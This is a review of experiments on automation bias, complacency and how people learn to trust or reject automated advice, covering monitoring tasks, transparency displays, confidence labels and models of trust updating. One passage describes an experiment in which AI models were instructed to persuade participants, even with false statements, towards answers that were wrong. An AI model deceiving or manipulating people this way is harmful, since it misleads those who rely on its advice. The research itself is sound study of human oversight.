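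Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Langer, that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning it if it keeps behaving the same way. This differs from the common claim that high reliability makes people complacent. For example, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises research in which complacency was greatest when reliability was both high and constant. In the 1992 report, high and low constant reliability did not lead to significantly different results, but each level had only six participants, too few to rule out a difference. Another experiment that Merritt and colleagues review found that people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

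In the other founding experiment, Skitka's students flew a simplified aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*. Aviation Today raised the same question for the aviation industry in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The table shows average errors per student, converted from the scores in Skitka's report to NASA.

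| Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong directive | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| All 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong directives, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23 percent followed all of them.

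The aid still prevented more errors than it caused, about 11 per student compared with about six. But the students' own checking added almost nothing. Someone who obeyed every prompt and never looked at a gauge would have made 12 errors, and the students averaged 11.33.

The 3 percent figure overstates how vigilant the unaided students were. On the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any response, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing the event. On the other 88, only a correct response counted, and the unaided students failed to give one 18 percent of the time. The same scoring applied to both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them on the unannounced events.

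The students estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, so they did not follow it because they overrated it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The students gave these answers in a questionnaire after the flight, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

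Adding a second person did not significantly change the number of errors in a follow-up experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each. The second student in each pair also had a page of multiplication problems to work through.

### Complacency as a shift of attention

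People seem to miss automation failures mainly when they have other work to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants the gauges as their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. In another experiment in the 1992 report, a computer took over one of three tasks. People steered better when it handled the gauges or the fuel. But when the researchers later asked about small irregularities in the computer's work, participants reported 25 to 50 percent of them, depending on the task.

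Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. In eye-tracking studies they review, people who missed a machine's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the machine was doing. Two groups of researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem, since people can have a display in view without paying attention to it.

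Researchers can get a more exact record of what a person checks by hiding each reading until the person asks for it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, where engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph revealed its reading for 10 seconds. Two to four readings were usually enough to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis of a fault, so the log of clicks showed whether a student had checked it properly.

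In two earlier experiments with this kind of task, 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that most of these people had not opened all the readings they needed. Most of the errors therefore happened because people had not looked at the evidence, rather than because they chose to believe the aid over it. The 2012 experiments also suggested that some people see the contradictory reading and discount it, while others open it without taking it in.

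### How much checking is enough?

None of this proves that people checked too little. Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed fault is not evidence of complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults while looking elsewhere. Only checking below that rate counts as complacency, as in the definition given earlier. Merritt and colleagues also consider it circular to infer complacency from the errors it is supposed to explain.

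The best rate of checking depends on how likely a check is to reveal a fault, how much harm a missed fault does, and how much the check takes away from other tasks. In the 1992 experiment, a fault the computer missed stayed on the gauge for 10 seconds, so to be sure of seeing every one, a participant had to glance at the gauges at least every 10 seconds, or about 60 times in 10 minutes. That is 30 glances for each fault missed by the more reliable computer, and between eight and nine for each fault missed by the less reliable one. Whether 30 glances are worthwhile depends on how much missing a fault matters compared with steering poorly. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel and also to catch whatever the computer missed, but didn't specify how much each mattered, so nobody can calculate the best rate.

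Even so, the people with the constant computer probably checked too little. Those with the variable computer caught many more faults without steering or managing fuel measurably worse, so the extra checking seems to have interfered little with their other tasks, although a modest effect could go undetected in a group of 12. The computer that missed seven faults every 10 minutes also gave people much more reason to check than the one that missed two, yet they were not significantly better at catching its failures.

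Skitka's experiment supports the same conclusion. If the students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to steering, they should have steered better than those without it, but they did not. The students with the aid may have been saving themselves effort, but both groups rated the tasks as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard.

The right rate of checking changes if the aid deteriorates, but people may be slow to notice the deterioration. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analysed data from 60 people whose aid became 5 or 10 percent less reliable without warning, or stayed the same. Participants were less likely to report small drops if the aid had started at 90 percent reliability than if it had started at 75 percent. Statistically, five extra errors in 100 trials should be easier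 to detect with the better aid, because its number of errors varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3, compared with 4.3 for the worse one. But participants may have noticed the errors and attributed them to bad luck, so the unreported drops don't necessarily mean that they failed to check.

### When an aid is worse than none

Supervisors can do worse with an aid than without one, even though an ideal supervisor would ignore an aid that made things worse. In a review of earlier experiments, *Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?*, Wickens and Dixon estimated that this may happen when a diagnostic aid is right less than about 70 percent of the time. Later papers put the threshold at 70 to 75 percent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), this happens because, although people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, some still depend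 on it when they would do better to ignore it.

A single reliability threshold is at best a rule of thumb for tasks in which faults are common. In the rare-fault example, an alarm with a dead battery would miss all ten faults but still be right on 990 of 1,000 occasions, making it 99 percent reliable, far above the threshold. The working aid catches nine of the ten faults but is only 90 percent reliable.

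The kind of mistake an aid makes also affects performance. Both imperfect aids in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues were right 60 percent of the time. Students whose aid gave false alarms were less able to tell faults from normal readings than students with no aid (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03) and took more than twice as long to respond. Students whose aid missed faults did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure, but the groups had at most eight members, so a smaller harm from misses could have gone undetected.

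The threshold also doesn't account for how good people are at the task. An aid that is right 65 percent of the time might help someone who would otherwise guess, but hinder an expert. When people sorted distorted photographs for Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, they benefited even from an AI that was less accurate than they were, because it could recognise some images that they could not.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, compared aids on either side of the threshold. University students judged whether easy and difficult shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, and learned after each trial whether they were right. They worked without help, with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, or with one that was right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Each aid had its own cartoon figure. In the first experiment,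 36 students used one aid at a time. In the second, another 36 saw the two aids and the unaided trials in random order.

In both experiments, students responded more slowly with the useless aid than with no aid. In the second, they were also slightly less accurate with it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). In that experiment, the 82 percent aid made them more accurate than no aid on the difficult shapes but made no detectable difference on the easy ones.

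These results fit a threshold between 50 and 82 percent, but they cannot place it more exactly, and they may understate the harm from aids. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the first experiment because they were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. They took this as a sign that the four were not engaged in the task, but people who relied too much on the aid would also be expected to do this badly. The students also had only one task, with the shape always in view, and could discount a bad suggestion after a brief delay. A supervisor with other work may never look at the gauge that would show the aid to be wrong.

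## Accepting or rejecting recommended plans in simulated control rooms

People who miss a fault on a gauge often have not looked at the gauge. In the uninhabited-vehicle task, however, the advice and the evidence against it are on the same screen, and the student has nothing else to do. Experiments with this task can therefore show how well novices tell good plans from bad ones when they can check them, and whether a more informative display helps.

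### What the display shows and how researchers score the answers

The Recommender's mistakes about conditions such as rain do not always change its advice. Suppose travel time carries 80 percent of the weight, one vehicle needs 30 minutes, and a storm marked on its path adds 14 minutes. If the Recommender adds only 10, it estimates 40 minutes instead of 44. It will then wrongly make this vehicle Plan A if the other vehicle needs 42 minutes, but the same error does no harm if the other needs 50, because the first vehicle is still faster.

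The researchers call a display more transparent if it shows more about how the Recommender reached its advice. A low-transparency display shows only the weight of each score. Medium transparency adds bar charts of the vehicles' final scores. High transparency also marks on each bar which conditions the Recommender counted and how much each added or subtracted, so a student can compare the 10 on the chart with the 14 on the map.

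Most of these experiments report the share of correct plans students accept (h in the earlier formulas) and the share of wrong plans they reject (1 − m).

In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues used the stricter scoring mentioned earlier, which counts a hit only if the student also correctly judges the Recommender's information. Students chose one of three buttons: Plan A with accurate information, Plan A with inaccurate information, or Plan B with inaccurate information.

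### A more reliable Recommender

Gegoff and colleagues recruited 193 students and other community members, who each completed 120 missions with up to a minute per mission. The Recommender was 65 percent reliable for about half of them and 90 percent reliable for the rest. These reliability percentages refer to accurate information, not correct plans. Within each group, about half had medium transparency and half had high transparency. The researchers told participants that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", without giving a figure.

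Participants accepted 93 percent of correct plans when the Recommender was 90 percent reliable, and 88 percent when it was 65 percent reliable. They also decided about three seconds faster with the more reliable Recommender and trusted it more (3.14 against 2.30 on a five-point scale). The difference in acceptance of correct plans was large with medium transparency, but with high transparency it was small enough to be due to chance.

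Gegoff and colleagues concluded that high transparency had removed the extra disuse that goes with a less reliable machine. That may be right, but their scoring cannot establish it because the hit rate doesn't show how many correct plans participants rejected. Participants could also lose a hit by misjudging the information, and the high-transparency display made inaccurate information much easier to spot. The same pattern appeared on the 90 missions that were identical for both reliability groups, so the mix of missions doesn't explain it.

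The evidence on misuse is weaker. With high transparency, participants rejected 76 percent of the wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender and 65 percent from the more reliable one, a significant difference on what appears to be a one-sided test (p = 0.02). With medium transparency, reliability made no detectable difference, and a test of whether its effect differed between the two displays was inconclusive (p = 0.12). The group with the 90 percent reliable Recommender also saw few wrong plans. Only 12 of each person's missions contained inaccurate information, and in some of those Plan A was still right, so a single decision could change a person's rejection rate by more than eight percentage points.

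If the difference is real, a likely reason is that people who expect few errors do not study the display closely. Decisions were fastest when both reliability and transparency were high, which fits this explanation. But nobody recorded where participants looked, so they may instead have looked at the chart and failed to understand it.

### A higher rate of misuse can mean fewer errors

People can be more likely to accept any given wrong plan from a more reliable machine, yet accept fewer wrong plans in total because the machine recommends fewer of them.

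| | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans in 100 missions | 35 | 10 |
| Share of wrong plans accepted | 20% | 40% |
| Number of wrong plans accepted | 7 | 4 |

The rate of misuse doubles with the more reliable machine, but the number of wrong plans accepted falls from seven to four. Its users would have to accept more than 70 percent of its wrong plans to exceed the total accepted by users of the other machine.

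In the real experiment, participants with the more reliable Recommender probably accepted fewer wrong plans in total. With high transparency, they accepted 35 percent of wrong plans, compared with 24 percent in the less reliable group, but only 12 of their missions contained inaccurate information, compared with 42. If the same proportion of inaccuracies led to a wrong plan in both groups, they accepted nearly 60 percent fewer wrong plans.

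The number of errors is the better guide for choosing which of two machines to install, but the rate matters more when relying on the supervisor to stop a rare but disastrous plan. It gives the chance that the supervisor will accept such a plan once the machine has proposed it.

### Transparency and stated confidence

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. The students had 25 seconds for each mission, and the Recommender was right on 75 percent of them. For 67 of the students, a label rated the Recommender's confidence in its plan as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained meant 90 and 60 percent. The labels were accurate, since highly confident plans were right on 45 of 50 missions and somewhat confident ones on 30 of 50.

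The table uses the earlier measures of discrimination (d′) and leaning (c, which becomes more negative as people lean more towards acceptance). The last two rows cover only the students who saw the labels.

| Missions | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 86% | 72% | 1.81 | −0.25 |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.15 | −0.39 |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
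| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

High transparency made students better at telling correct plans from wrong ones, and also more inclined to accept plans in general. Both changes raise acceptance of correct plans. For wrong plans, the first lowers acceptance and the second raises it, and here the two effects cancelled out. The rates imply that, over 100 missions, high transparency reduced the number of correct plans rejected from about 10 or 11 to seven, while the number of wrong plans accepted stayed at about seven. Students also decided a second faster on average and found the work slightly easier.

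With low transparency, students were right on about 82 or 83 percent of missions, about the same as in their 20 practice missions without advice. Since they had more experience by the time they received advice, advice with so little explanation may have barely helped them. They still did better than the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting every plan.

The paper's warning that transparency can lead people to over-rely on wrong advice needs some qualification. According to signal detection theory, if both kinds of error are equally serious, the value of c that produces the fewest errors is

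c = −ln[q / (1 − q)] / d′

where q is the machine's reliability and ln is the natural logarithm. With the average d′ values in the table, the best c would be about −0.61 for low transparency and −0.51 for high. The students' −0.25 and −0.39 were both on the cautious side, so by leaning further towards acceptance they moved closer to the best policy. (The calculation treats the group's averages as if they belonged to one typical student.) It would be a move in the wrong direction if accepting a wrong plan did much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

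The confidence labels did not help students tell correct plans from wrong ones, and students who saw the labels were no more accurate overall than students who did not. When the label read "highly confident", students decided faster and accepted more plans, both correct and wrong. This shift towards acceptance was in the right direction, because advice that is right nine times in ten deserves more acceptance than advice that is right six times in ten.

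However, the change was too small. By the formula, the best value of c for somewhat confident plans is −0.22, and the students' value was almost exactly that. For highly confident plans, the best value is −1.22, but the students reached only −0.53. They still overruled the Recommender too often, even though they could tell from the label that these plans were the least worth checking. Over 50 highly confident missions, they made about six errors. They would have made five by accepting every plan, and about four by making the best use of their own judgment.

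Confidence information can have a larger effect when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. The same paper contrasts its results with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice in flight. The pilots' aid was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high but only 25 percent of the time when it was low. Pilots could improve by rejecting the low-confidence advice, as some reported doing. In the vehicle task, even the less confident plans were right more often than wrong, so a student who rejected them would have made more errors.

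### Letting people choose what they see

People might read a detailed display more carefully when they have asked for it than when it is always there. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025. In some missions the display was set to low or high transparency, and in others the students chose between the two. When given the choice, the 73 students in the first experiment chose high transparency on 39 percent of missions, and the 88 in the second on 43 percent, although they did not have to wait for the extra information. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it.

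In the first experiment, students asked for more information on missions they rated harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9), but not on those where a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make them more accurate in either experiment than being given one display or the other.

High transparency had less effect than usual in these experiments. In the first, it raised the share of correct plans accepted from 88 to 92 percent, but students got no better at telling correct plans from incorrect ones, so it only made them more willing to accept plans. The researchers had mixed low- and high-transparency missions in random order, which may have kept students from developing a consistent way of reading the charts. The second experiment presented each display in a separate block. Discrimination still did not differ significantly overall, but in the final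 block, students with high transparency discriminated better than those with low transparency.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six experiments with this task. On average, high transparency helped participants tell correct plans from wrong ones, made them more inclined to accept plans overall, and sped up their decisions. They accepted correct plans more often, but there was no detectable difference in how often they rejected wrong ones. The pooled result is more trustworthy than any single experiment, though all six came from the same research group.

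### Information without a recommendation

A recommendation gives people an answer before they have finished working one out, which might discourage them from reading the rest of the display. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of recommendations from that of charts. Each of their 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5 percent of the time, and 60 without one. About a third of the students had no charts, a third had charts of the final scores, and a third had charts that also showed the calculation.

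Students chose the right vehicle on 89 percent of missions with a recommendation and 85 percent without. Those who had charts also judged after each mission whether the information was accurate. They were right 93 percent of the time with a recommendation and 94 percent without. This supports the idea that a recommendation makes people read less carefully, but the difference was less than one mission in 60. The gain in correct vehicle choices was several times larger.

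The charts significantly improved students' choices when they came with a recommendation (p = 0.01) but not when they came alone. The difference between these two effects was not significant (p = 0.28), so the charts may have helped a little in both cases, and the results do not establish that the information is useful only for checking advice. The experiment also does not support the view that designers should provide the information and withhold the recommendation.

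### Steering to avoid a collision

Students made worse use of advice in a task where they had to predict movement. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked psychology students to steer an on-screen ship away from another ship. An aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn, and the student had eight seconds to choose. It based its recommendation on how far apart the ships would pass, how far the student's ship would stray from its course, and a navigation rule that generally favours turning right to pass behind the other ship.

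In the first experiment, 72 students dealt with 32 situations that called for a turn, and Caskade recommended the right direction in 28. The students followed 72 percent of its correct advice and 68 percent of its wrong advice, a difference that was not significant. On average, each student therefore rejected about eight correct recommendations and accepted about three wrong ones, whereas someone who always followed the advice would have made four errors.

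The students had learned the navigation rule beforehand, and it influenced them more than the quality of the advice. When Caskade was correct, they followed 82 percent of its recommendations to turn right but 61 percent of those to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which Caskade ignored the rule. They argue that students became more willing to turn left once they knew that Caskade had taken the rule into account. But the paper gives the earlier rate for left turns as 63 percent in one place and 48 percent in another. If 63 percent is correct, the rate did not rise. The two experiments also used different students and different versions of the algorithm, so the comparison is weak evidence that this knowledge made the difference.

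A second experiment, with 56 students, tested stated confidence. Caskade was now right in 24 of the 32 situations that required a turn, and half the students saw a percentage for its confidence. This had no detectable effect on how often they followed its advice, how far apart the ships passed or how much they trusted it. Together, the two groups followed 75 percent of the correct advice and about 57 percent of the wrong advice. (The second figure is uncertain, since the paper also reports 46 percent for wrong left turns and 54 percent for wrong right turns, which cannot average 57.)

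| Situation | Confidence shown | Turn advice correct | Turn advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence figures may have been of little use because they varied so little. Caskade's accuracy ranged from 59 percent on the hardest cases to 100 percent on the easiest, but the displayed confidence ranged only from 65 to 80 percent. A student who took the figures literally would have underestimated Caskade on the easiest cases and overestimated it on the hardest. Figures that matched its true accuracy might have worked better.

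Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on Caskade more in hard situations, where they needed help most, but found that they relied on it less. They suggest that Caskade's mistakes in these situations made students trust it less. A simpler possibility is that students' own judgment usually matches correct advice in easy situations but matches it less often in hard ones, where they are closer to guessing. The rate of following advice would then fall as situations got harder, even if students ignored Caskade. A group working without the aid could have separated the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

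### How advice enters a decision

Response times can help show how people use advice while deciding. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues collected 2,400 decisions from each of 24 people, some psychology students. In each trial, two aircraft flew towards an intersection at the same height, and the participant took a few seconds to judge whether they would come within five nautical miles of each other. In half the trials, an aid labelled the pair "conflict" or "non-conflict" and was right 90% of the time. The other half were matching trials without the aid.

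| | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without aid | Correct response with aid | Correct response without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials where the aid was right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Trials where the aid was wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Participants were right about 92 percent of the time with the aid, slightly more often than either they or the aid alone. They had a strong reason to check its advice, because the payment formula deducted nine times as much for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice, and always agreeing with the aid would have earned them no bonus. The researchers told participants that accepting wrong advice would cost them more, but not how much more.

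Strickland and colleagues explained these results with a model in which two tallies of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "non-conflict", grow until one reaches a threshold and determines the answer. Both tallies draw on what the person sees of the aircraft. Advice could add to the tally for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow the tally for the opposite answer (inhibition).

With enough excitation, the advice alone could bring a tally to the threshold, and the person would misuse the aid by answering without having considered the aircraft. Inhibition cannot do this, because slowing one answer does not produce the other. Excitation should also speed up answers that agree with the aid, while inhibition should slow down answers that contradict it. The table fits inhibition, since correct answers were no faster when the aid was right but took almost half a second longer when it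 was wrong. When the researchers fitted the model to each person's answers and times, they found a little excitation, much more inhibition and almost no change in the thresholds.

Participants who gained more accuracy from correct advice also lost more from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). They therefore differed mainly in how much weight they gave the advice, and much less in how well they could tell when it was wrong.

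A follow-up by the same group, *Automated decision aids* (2023), used aids that were right 75 or 95 percent of the time. Participants treated the less accurate aid mainly as an adviser, as before, but the more accurate aid's advice fed directly into their decisions. This direct effect was larger in people who trusted the aid more. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better.

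This could explain why participants in the vehicle task seemed to accept a larger share of the wrong plans from a more reliable Recommender. But nobody has yet fitted the model to that task, and people may combine advice with their own judgment differently when they have time to work through the numbers. Comparing two vehicles takes around 15 seconds and involves some arithmetic, whereas judging two aircraft takes about two seconds.

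### What students can reveal about operators

The experiments are useful for comparing displays. Researchers can give students the same missions with and without a chart, know the right answer to each, and collect thousands of decisions, which they could rarely do in a working control room. If students cannot spot a wrong plan when the error is visible on a chart, a designer has reason to doubt that the chart alone will keep anyone else from accepting wrong plans.

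The exact rates are much less likely to apply to working operators. Students in the vehicle task had completed only about 20 practice missions before they started, and they were still improving when they finished. In the 2025 experiments, the benefits of high transparency appeared mainly in the later blocks, so an experienced operator might gain more from it. An operator with other duties might gain less if they have no time to read the charts. Students also chose between two fixed plans, while an operator could often correct the Recommender's mistake and ask for a new plan.

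*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that studies of experts in more realistic simulations, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found that transparency improves performance. But these experts often watched an automated system and intervened when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time. They could therefore make omission errors, which the vehicle task cannot measure.

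Students also saw results after every mission, so they could keep track of how reliable the Recommender was and how well they did when they overruled it. Operators may not find out for hours whether a plan was good, and if they reject it, they may never learn what would have happened.

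## How users learn an adviser's reliability

Students in the vehicle task learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. With this kind of feedback, a user can find out how often an adviser is wrong and on which kinds of case. The overall error rate helps the user decide how readily to accept advice in general, but to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, the user has to know which kinds of case the adviser gets wrong.

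Users need to see many recommendations to learn an adviser's overall accuracy. After 10 recommendations from a machine that is 80 percent reliable, the share that were correct has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so a user could easily have seen 70 or 90 percent. After 100 recommendations, the standard deviation is 4 points. Learning which cases the machine gets wrong can be easier or harder, depending on how many features distinguish those cases and whether the machine fails on them every time or only sometimes.

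Without feedback, users can judge an adviser only indirectly, by comparing its advice with answers they already know or by noticing that the advice is absurd. According to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people in some earlier experiments learned the quality of human advisers this way. For example, an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 plainly knows little about it. Novices are the least able to use such clues because they know the least about the subject.

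### Advice from a model that is never right

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with and without feedback. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. They also rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation.

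The first four questions were ones the participant had already answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the group, the model argued for the correct answer on all four, two or none of them. On the final question, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the model's answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Own confidence on final question | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
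|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI model | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The 123 undergraduates in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, and they followed the model less if it had been wrong before. Even so, 61 percent of those whose model had been wrong all four times switched to its answer on the final question. That question was one of those they had felt least sure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The 61 percent is significantly higher than that, but it overstates the model's remaining influence. In switching rates, only the difference between the always-right and never-right models was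 statistically clear.

The 128 undergraduates in the second experiment got no feedback, and the model's accuracy made no difference to them. A bad model was hard to detect because each student had two right answers and two wrong ones, and students were about equally sure of all four. An always-right model's answers matched only the two right ones, and a never-right model's matched only the two wrong ones, so students saw two agreements and two disagreements in either case and could recognize the bad model only by the quality of its arguments. Outside the laboratory, people whose confident answers are mostly right could also notice that a bad adviser often contradicts those answers. In these experiments, however, 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

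The students resisted some of the bad arguments. When the models disputed one of the students' first four answers, the always-right model persuaded them 83 percent of the time and the never-right model 53 percent. But the students did not distrust the never-right model when they later reached a question they were unsure about.

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. The final question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was misuse. Feedback again made students follow the always-right model more than the never-right one. Without feedback, slightly more students followed the never-right model, but this difference could easily be chance. Students who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer switched 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent after a conversation,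 but feedback affected their use of good and bad hints much as it affected other students' use of good and bad conversations.

The 67 percent who accepted a wrong answer from the model that had always been right were acting reasonably. They had just learned from feedback that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the model had been right every time. A good record is a sound reason to accept more advice, but people will then also accept more wrong advice unless they can recognise it.

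The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Of the 263 online adults who received advice, those advised by GPT-5 took its record into account, but those advised by a human did not detectably do so. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". GPT-5 did persuade 83 percent of the people it disagreed with on the first question, but it was usually arguing for the right answer then. In a comparison that allowed for this, a good record raised persuasion from 74 to 90 percent (p = 0.04), so people may also gain some trust.

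The models were told to persuade people as effectively as possible and were allowed to make false statements. An ordinary assistant might persuade fewer people because it would argue less forcefully, or it might persuade more because it could argue for the answer it would normally give. Participants also earned nothing for right answers. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants became more selective when they received payment along with feedback.

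### How an estimate changes after each result

Experiments with only five questions reveal little about how people revise their view of an adviser from one case to the next. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) examines this using data from 240 undergraduates in three earlier experiments. The students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, they saw the right answer and estimated the probability that the next recommendation would be correct. In most conditions, the reliability of the advice rose or fell at some point without warning.

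The simplest way to learn is to count. In the Bayesian model that the researchers tested, the estimate is

r = (p + correct) / (p + q + correct + wrong)

where p and q express the person's starting belief as if it came from earlier correct and wrong recommendations. Every result carries the same weight, however old it is.

Under the "delta rule", the person instead moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

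new r = old r + α × (result − old r)

The result is 1 if the advice was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Older results gradually lose influence.

In a two-speed version of this rule, the person keeps two estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A difference that large suggests that something has changed, so the person reports the fast estimate instead.

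The table covers a user who receives ten correct recommendations, then two incorrect ones, then another correct one. The starting estimate of 74 percent, the learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold of 30 points are the average fitted values from one of the experimental conditions. The Bayesian column gives the starting belief as much weight as ten recommendations, an assumption made for this example.

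| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Two-speed report | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| After ten correct | 81% | 100% | 81% | 87% |
| After one error | 78% | 65% | 78% | 83% |
| After a second error | 76% | 42% | 42% | 79% |
| After the next correct one | 77% | 62% | 77% | 80% |

The first error lowers the slow estimate by 0.03 × 81, or about two points. The second error pushes the fast estimate more than 30 points below the slow one, so the reported figure falls sharply until a single success restores it.

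The two-speed rule fitted the students' estimates best in seven of the eight conditions, and in the eighth once the researchers left out one unusual participant. The Bayesian model did poorly because the students gave too much weight to the latest result. The other models assumed that people recall particular past cases, or that they leave an estimate alone until it seems wrong and then change it abruptly. Individual students differed widely, however. The researchers could identify a clear best model for 83 percent of them. Among these students, 47 percent of those in the condition with the smallest drop in reliability showed no sign of learning.

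Reacting strongly to recent errors is sensible if the machine may have broken down or come under attack, but it leads to disuse if the machine's reliability is constant. A machine that is 80 percent reliable makes two errors in a row about once every 30 recommendations on average, and a user whose estimate then fell to 42 percent would have reason to reject the next piece of advice in a two-option task. In the ship experiments, recent errors were slightly misleading because the researchers had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block, so one error made another slightly less likely. Strickland and colleagues modelled only students' estimates, and left open how a change in the estimate affects what people accept.

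### Learning which recommendations to reject

The ship classifier's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so students could learn only its overall reliability. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to recognise wrong recommendations. Their 200 online participants watched coloured dots for one second. An AI then named a colour as having the most dots and gave its confidence, and participants judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants received feedback after each of the 50 trials.

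For some participants, high confidence meant that the AI was probably right. In their first ten trials, they accepted 72 percent of the AI's right answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones. In their last ten, they accepted 90 and 18 percent. Their overall acceptance rate fell only from 60 to 54 percent, while their error rate fell from 38 to 14 percent. Their discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.6 to 2.2.

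People learned about as well when the AI was consistently overconfident or underconfident. They had much more trouble when the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy in that group rose from 42 to 69 percent, but 44 percent of participants in it failed to reach 60 percent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups.

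Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with two numbers, b and w:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

The parameter b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its reported confidence. Participants began with an average b of 0.6, so they expected the AI to be right 65 percent of the time when it reported 50 percent confidence. When the confidence signal was reversed, successful learners ended with a w of about −2.2. The others ended with a w close to zero, so they had stopped relying on the AI's reported confidence but had not discovered that they could use it in reverse.

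These confidence figures were unusually informative, since an ideal user could have judged the AI correctly 97 percent of the time. Users of the ship-steering aid Caskade had far less to learn from because its confidence figures fell within a narrow range.

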